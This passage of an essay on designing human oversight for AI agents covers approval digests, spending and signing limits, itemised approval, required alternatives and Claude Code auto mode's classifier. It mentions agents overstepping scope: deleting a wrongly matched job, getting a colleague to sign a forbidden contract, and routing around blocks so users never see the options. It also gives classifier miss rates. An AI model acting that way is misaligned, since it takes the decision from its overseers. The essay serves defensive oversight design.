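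A *holding period* delays an action so that someone can stop it. Its effect depends heavily on what happens if nobody answers. If the agent goes ahead after 24 hours, a manager who is travelling may return to a cancelled contract. If the request lapses, the contract is safe but a good offer may expire. A Modern War Institute article on military systems argues that a system should abort a high-stakes action when authorization doesn't arrive in time. It also recommends enforcing this outside the AI model, so that nobody can get around the rule by persuading the model. For low-stakes changes that are easy to reverse, letting the agent proceed after a delay is probably fine.

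### Approval for one exact action

Suppose the manager approves "move us to a better booking system". The agent still has to decide which supplier to use, when to cancel the old contract and what to tell customers, and it could treat the approval as permission for all three decisions.

The UT Austin slides describe a way to prevent this. The agent first prepares a full description of the action, including its targets, values, timing and the conditions that must hold. The software computes a *digest* of the description, a short code that changes if any detail changes. The person's approval applies only to that digest, works once and expires after, say, 15 minutes. Just before acting, the software checks that the conditions still hold, and afterwards it records what happened.

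In the booking example, the manager might approve cancelling the old contract on 30 June, provided that supplier B's system has passed its tests. If the agent changes the date, or the tests fail on 29 June, the approval no longer applies and the agent has to ask again. Without the second check, a cancellation that was sensible when the manager approved it could be harmful by the time the agent carries it out.

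This protects the manager against the agent taking a different action from the one they saw. It doesn't make them read the request. The slides describe the design but don't test how well it works. A short expiry also means more repeat requests, which can make people less attentive. An exact description of the move to supplier A also contains no information about supplier B.

### Limits on spending and signing

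*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. A spending limit would have prevented this. A bank can enforce the limit, so that it works even if the agent forgets its instructions.

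The firm needs a limit on the agent's total spending as well as on each purchase, because the agent can make several small purchases. The Commission similarly adds related deals together. Neither limit stops the agent from signing a contract that charges the firm only for leaving, so it is safer to let the agent negotiate contracts but allow only a person to sign them. The firm should tell suppliers this in writing, so that they can't rely on the agent's apparent authority.

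Shavit and colleagues leave open whether contracts should always need a user's approval. They also warn that an agent could get around a restriction by persuading someone else to take the forbidden action. A booking agent that can't sign contracts might email a colleague who can and describe the contract as already agreed.

These limits can make the firm miss a discount or a deal that expires overnight. An option to buy is sometimes a good compromise. Suppose the agent can pay supplier B a fee worth 2 points, owed whatever the manager decides, to keep its trial available for a month. After the fee, the trial is worth 83 points to the manager and supplier A is worth 58. The manager can still pick the trial, which would have been a bad choice if the agent had already signed A's contract, because of its 40-point exit fee.

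The main argument for such limits is that an agent can't spend money it has no access to. There is little direct evidence on how often they prevent AI agents from making unwanted commitments.

### One subject at a time

Most US state constitutions have a *single-subject rule*, which limits each bill to one subject to prevent riders. Courts can strike down a law that breaks the rule, but they have to decide what counts as one subject, and a heading such as "public finance" could cover almost anything. The rule can also hinder fair compromises between groups that want different things.

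A more useful test is whether each part of an agent's request works without the others. The database fix works on its own, so the manager should be able to approve it and refuse supplier C. An agent that bundles several parts should explain why they would fail separately.

Approving a plan item by item takes more time, and splitting it too finely hides the combined effect. Interior's new rules let its bureaus cover one project with several categorical exclusions, each for a different part. That saves work, but parts that normally do little harm could do more together. Officials still have to check for unusual circumstances. A manager also needs to see the whole plan as well as its separable parts, particularly when an agent moves customers to a new supplier one group at a time.

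No one has tested whether reviewers make better choices when an agent's request is split into separate items. The experiments on splitting code changes offer only indirect support.

### A duty to show alternatives

The National Environmental Policy Act requires an impact statement to describe a reasonable range of feasible alternatives, including the effects of doing nothing. The people who decide and those who might object can then see what else could be done.

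Environmental review seems to affect some agency decisions. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements* reports many instances where information about a project's design and possible alternatives influenced what an agency decided. We can't tell from these cases how often the analysis changes nothing, or whether the changes were worth the work. Impact statements can take two years and run to 150 pages, or 300 for complex projects.

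Whoever defines a project's purpose can still narrow the choice of alternatives. The Bureau of Reclamation's *BOR 2026 NEPA Guidance Document* (2026) tells staff to include only alternatives that are feasible, meet the project's purpose, fall within the bureau's jurisdiction and, where applicable, meet the applicant's goals. Critics of a similar provision in the Interior Department's handbook said it would exclude appropriate alternatives. The department replied that officials must consider an applicant's goals but needn't adopt them.

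An agent could do the same with the booking system. If it defines the purpose as "replace the current system by the end of the month", keeping the system and running a trial are ruled out before the comparison starts. The manager should therefore write the purpose, or at least approve it first.

Another safeguard is to let other people add options. *New NEPA Regulations and Guidance* (Campbell, 2026) advises conservation groups to submit their own proposals early, so that the Bureau of Land Management has to respond to them. The firm's front-desk staff could likewise suggest suppliers before the agent writes its report. This is one of the few measures that can help when the agent has missed the best option.

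The report can be short. It should describe what happens if the manager refuses, give two or three substantially different alternatives, and list the main options the agent rejected and why. In the Agentic Path Maps experiment, three analyses helped people about as much as nine. An agent could still satisfy the rule with weak alternatives, such as a supplier the firm can't afford. The manager can check for this by occasionally asking someone else to research the same question.

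### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's auto mode applies some of these ideas without asking a person to approve each action. It lets an agent read files and use other tools that can't change anything. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because version control keeps earlier copies and so people can review the changes. Most other actions go to a classifier.

Auto mode's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. The classifier treats a chain of commands as one action, and it treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized unless the user has approved it. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because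 the job might belong to someone else.

The check has two stages. The first is quick and cautious, and on its own it would block 8.5% of harmless actions. The second rechecks the flagged actions more carefully, which cuts false blocks to 0.4% but raises the share of real oversteps the classifier misses from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 cases to test, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

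Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier would block about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones. Most blocks would then be mistakes, though usually minor ones, because the agent can try another way.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), which doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history. Asking the user to approve the exact action would remove that ambiguity, but it would also interrupt the user again.

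Anthropic has since added categories of action that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. Apollo Research tested the classifier with invented attacks, and after Anthropic made improvements, the share of those attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Auto mode protects the user's fallback by using a classifier to block some destructive actions. It does much less to preserve the user's choice between alternatives, because the agent often responds to a block by finding another route itself, and the user may never learn that there were several.

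### Company policies and the law

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents on how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an agent should stay within an agreed scope and should limit and report its side effects, especially ones that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude encourages it to avoid needless waiting, for example by making its choices clear and reversible, but to take special care before destructive actions. These documents guide training but don't physically prevent an agent from overstepping, and the models that overstepped in AuthorizationBench came from companies that try to train against it.

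Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that lawmakers have delayed the high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They add that many agents won't count as high-risk. The category covers systems for listed uses, such as education or the administration of justice, and safety components of certain regulated products, so an agent that chooses booking software would probably fall outside it. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight poorly suits systems designed to run largely on their own.

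Singapore's framework is specifically about AI agents, and companies can adopt it now. It recommends human approval at checkpoints and limits on what an agent can access.

The table separates the power to stop an agent from the power to choose among alternatives. Its entries are judgements about what each measure does when it works.

| Measure | Power to stop | Power to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Standstill, drafts and holding periods | Strong, because refusal leaves things as they were | Partial. Other options stay open, but the overseer may not know about them |
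| Approval of an exact action | Strong | Weak |
| No authority to sign contracts | Strong for contracts | Partial, for the same reason as a standstill |
| Item-by-item approval | Strong | Good among the listed parts |
| Duty to show alternatives | None by itself | Strong, if the alternatives are real |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Good for actions it recognises as dangerous | Weak |
| Article 14 | Strong, where it applies | Weak. Overseers can reject an output but have no right to see alternatives |
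| Singapore's framework | Good at the checkpoints | Depends on what the firm shows the reviewer |

The laws and products mostly protect the power to stop an agent. A firm that wants its managers to have a real choice has to add its own requirement to show them alternatives.

### Setting limits in advance

In Baum and colleagues' proposal, the overseer does much of the work before the agent starts by setting a *normative agenda*, which includes the values and rules the agent should follow and the conditions under which it should escalate.

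Managers already treat human staff much like this, setting goals and limits, leaving people to work, and judging the result. But a new employee learns from colleagues what the firm cares about, and a manager can ask whether the employee has understood. Baum and colleagues say neither is reliable with an AI agent, so the overseer has to write down what people would normally pick up.

For the booking project, the manager could let the agent collect quotes and run tests with invented customer data, but not sign, pay, cancel or delete. The agent would have to stop if an offer was about to expire, if a supplier wanted a commitment, or if it was about to drop an option that scored well on quality. The last condition matters because dropping an option is an omission, which a list of forbidden actions won't catch.

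This can go wrong if the manager forgets an important limit, the agent misreads it or fails to follow it, or the manager misses the problem at inspection. Baum and colleagues also discuss the objection that such an agenda gives people an illusion of control. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test whether overseers who plan ahead do better. They hold that the overseer must answer for what the agent does even when not at fault, because the overseer had the chance to take precautions.

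Inspection comes too late for an action that nobody can undo. Advance limits therefore work best alongside approval for a few specific steps.

### When an agent should act without asking

Every request for approval interrupts someone, and the agent may sit idle until they answer. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode, which asks less often, complete about 25% more pull requests. They chose the mode themselves, so they may have been more productive anyway, but fewer interruptions should account for some of the gain. Asking less often can also make the remaining reviews better, because requests compete for attention. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after dozens of prompts, and the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to turn the checks off.

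A firm can weigh these costs against the benefit of asking. Let *q* be the chance that the overseer knows or wants something that would change the decision, and *d* the chance that they would notice the problem if asked. Let *L* be the loss that would remain if the agent acted and the overseer then made the best of it, either by living with the change or by paying to reverse it. Finally, let *k* be the cost of asking, including delay and lost attention. The agent should ask if:

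q × d × L > k

The loss *L* is small when little is at stake or when the change is easy to reverse. The product *q* × *d* is what the overseer's knowledge is likely to contribute. The formula leaves out the chance that the overseer wrongly refuses a good action.

The table applies it to three steps in the booking project, assuming that *d* = 0.8 and *k* = 1. The chances are invented.

| Step | *q* | *L* | *q* × *d* × *L* | What the agent should do |
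|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request quotes and draft a comparison | 0.05 | 1 | 0.04 | Act |
| Ask supplier B to hold a trial place, with free release until Friday | 0.2 | 2 | 0.32 | Act, and tell the manager at once |
| Cancel the old contract | 0.6 | 5 | 2.4 | Ask |

After the cancellation, a manager who knows every option would replace the trial, worth 85, with supplier B, worth 80, so *L* is 5. A manager who has heard only of supplier C would pay the 10-point fee to restore the contract, so *L* would be 10 and the case for asking would be twice as strong. The agent should also show that manager the missing suppliers, because asking only for permission to cancel would not let the manager choose among them.

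Placing a hold on supplier B's trial keeps options open. If the manager is away and the offer is about to lapse, waiting would lose the trial. The agent should tell the manager about the hold promptly because releasing the place is free only until Friday.

If the manager were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, *d* would be 0.136 and the figure for the cancellation would fall to about 0.4, below the cost of asking. The low figure would mean that a prompt gives little protection, not that the cancellation is safe, so the firm should block the action or hold it until someone has time to look properly.

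The agent shouldn't be the only one to estimate these numbers, because an agent that is overconfident or scored on speed may underestimate *q*. The firm should require approval for decisions that the manager has reserved and for actions whose worst outcome nobody can estimate, whatever the formula gives. It should also add up expected losses across steps, since ten actions with an expected loss of 0.3 each total 3, well above the cost of one review. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents could "time out" at intervals until a person reauthorizes them, which would give the manager a chance to check the total.
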